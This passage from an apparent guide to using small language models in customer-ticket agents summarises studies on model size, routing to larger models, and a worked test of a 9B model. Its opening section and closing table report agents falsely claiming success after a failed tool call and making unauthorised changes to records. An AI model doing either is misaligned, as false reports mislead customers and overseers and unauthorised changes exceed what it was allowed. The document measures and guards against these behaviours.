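Rule 8 covers an agent that reports success after its tool has failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested six models on 100 requests, each with a failed tool result such as a missing attachment. It compared an ordinary prompt, an instruction not to make unsupported claims, and a required reply structure with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows how often the models falsely reported success.

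| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction | Required structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The instruction helped Llama much more than Ministral, so a tester can't assume that a warning in the prompt will work. The required structure worked well for every model, but every test case had a failed tool, so the study can't show whether the structure would also make models deny real successes.

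The model also fills in the evidence field itself, so the field isn't an independent check on the claim. About 10 of the 1,200 structured replies still reported a false success. A program outside the model can catch these by checking the tool log for a ticket number. Better still, the software can write the confirmation from the log, so the customer never depends on the model's account.

### Which agent work suits a small model

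*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models should handle most of agents' language model calls. Agent software typically uses long prompts to confine a general model to a few repeated tasks, so a small model trained for those tasks should be enough. The surrounding program usually needs one exact format, which a small model can learn in a few hours of training. Serving a 7B model also costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Large models would still handle open conversation and general reasoning.

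Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over about 60 percent of the calls in MetaGPT, 40 percent in Open Operator and 70 percent in Cradle, three open-source agents. These estimates are judgements about how each agent uses its model, and the team didn't test the replacements. For converting an agent to small models, they suggest logging its calls, removing personal data, grouping the calls into recurring tasks, and training a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

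One objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation understands language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues answer that training can close the gap and that agents break hard problems into simple parts. A second objection is that a busy central server may run a large model more cheaply than a company can run a small one that often sits idle. Belcak and colleagues accept that this depends on the case. A reader's letter on NVIDIA's page for replies adds that many banks can't send customer data to an outside provider, which favours small models. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default, with large ones as a fallback.

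Much of the dispute is about whether the work can be split into simple parts, and whether the small model must split it itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this with 16 open models and GPT-5 on tasks at six levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed at the five levels that use tools.

| Task | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one tool call | 96 | 84 | 98 |
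| Use one call's result in a second call | 76 | 84 | 82 |
| Choose the next step from a result | 32 | 56 | 51 |
| Combine sources that may conflict | 4 | 16 | 42 |
| Carry out a long plan under lasting constraints | 0 | 16 | 10 |

Small models did well on single calls. By the lower-bound standard, no model, including GPT-5, reached 80 percent on two-call chains or 60 percent on anything harder. The results therefore don't show that a large model would have made the harder work reliable. Each level has only five tasks, and other tasks could give different results.

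Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, found a sharper limit when testing models on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. When models chose every step, none below 5 billion parameters completed more than 5.9 percent of tasks. A model with 9 billion parameters completed 45.2 percent of the standard set.

They then had a larger model write a program for each task, which could send a small model narrow questions about the user's data. With a 27B model writing the programs, success on the standard tasks rose from 45.8 percent with no helper to 61.3 percent with a 2B helper. A 9B helper did no better, at 60.7 percent. The 27B model completed 81.0 percent when it chose every step itself, but then it had to read the user's data. This supports a narrower case for small models, that they can answer well-defined questions within a plan they are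 given but are much weaker at making the plan.

### Sending hard cases to a larger model

A system can also start with the small model and pass hard cases to a larger one. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) gives two conditions for this to improve results. The small model must do worse on the cases it passes on than on those it keeps, and the larger model must do better than the small one on the cases passed on.

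The small model's confidence doesn't always identify which answers to pass on. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), passing on the least confident answers gave consistent gains on two datasets but was hardly better than choosing at random on a third.

A router trained on a particular model's failures can do much better. In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) trained one to decide at each step whether a 7B to 14B model should continue or a large model should take over. Success on household tasks in a text game rose from 64.6 to 98.2 percent, with the large model handling 41.7 percent of steps. Success on command-line tasks rose from 81.1 to 93.3 percent, with the large model handling 33.9 percent. The team had also trained the small models on the large models' solutions to similar tasks, so a small model without that training would probably need more help.

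The saving depends on how often the small model passes a case to the large one. If the small model costs a tenth as much and always tries first, passing on 20 percent of cases costs 0.1 + 0.2, or 30 percent of the cost of using the large model for every case, a saving of 70 percent. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise puts the saving at about 70 percent. Passing on 42 percent of cases would save only 48 percent.

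Savings can be much smaller when failed attempts are long. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated a system in which a 30B model tries each software repair and a 355B model starts from scratch if the smaller one fails or runs out of time. The system used 16.4 percent less computing time than the large model alone, with no loss of accuracy. Predicting each task's difficulty perfectly would have saved 17.9 percent.

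None of these methods undoes a harmful action that the small model takes before it hands over. For rules 6 and 7, the company still needs limits that apply to both models.

### Deciding on the ticket model

Suppose the company tests its 9B model on 300 ordinary emails and on 300 special cases for each prohibition. It scores rules 1 to 5 from one run per email. For the prohibitions, it runs each case three times and counts a breach if any run breaks the rule.

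| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. JSON | 297 of 300 pass | Enforce the schema |
| 2. Summary length | 282 of 300 pass | Retry once, then accept |
| 3. Queue | 285 of 300 pass | Let the model choose |
| 4. Priority | 222 of 300 pass | Leave it to staff for now |
| 5. Order number | 294 of 300 pass | Blank any number that isn't in the email |
| 6. Card numbers | 2 breaches in 300 | Remove card numbers before the model reads the email |
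| 7. Other changes | 9 breaches in 300 | Remove every tool except the one that creates a ticket |
| 8. False reports | 0 breaches in 300 | Write confirmations from the tool log |

Suppose a person takes one minute to choose a queue or a priority, and each mistake adds five minutes of work. The model gets 5 percent of queues wrong, which adds an average of 0.25 minutes per ticket, so automating that choice saves 0.75 minutes per ticket. It gets 26 percent of priorities wrong, which adds an average of 1.3 minutes, longer than the one minute a person needs. The interval for priority accuracy runs from 69 to 79 percent, below the 80 percent threshold.

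*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of split in versions of Qwen3.5 adapted to choose among fixed answers. The 4B and 9B versions were nearly perfect at choosing a queue and recognising anger, though simple text-matching rules chose the queue equally well. They only partly applied a stated priority rule that combined urgency, anger and the customer's service tier. Rewording that rule shifted accuracy by 12 to 18 points across the three sizes tested.

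The company can therefore ask the model narrower questions, such as whether the customer is angry or unable to work. Ordinary code can then look up the service tier and calculate the priority. If this method gets 276 of 300 new emails right, the confidence interval for its accuracy is about 89 to 95 percent and mistakes add an average of 0.4 minutes per ticket, so the company can automate priority too. The model also needs an "unclear" option that sends the email to a person, because ambiguous requests led to the most unauthorised changes in the office tasks.

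Based on these results, the company should let the 9B model file new tickets, but not answer customers or update existing ones. It should repeat the test whenever the model, its compression, the prompt or the surrounding software changes. Even a sensible prompt change can make a model perform worse. When Karmakar and Chatterjee told models to plan, act and then submit, Ministral 3 8B's overall pass rate fell by 33 points. Between tests, staff can label 50 random tickets a week, which gives the company 300 new cases every six weeks.
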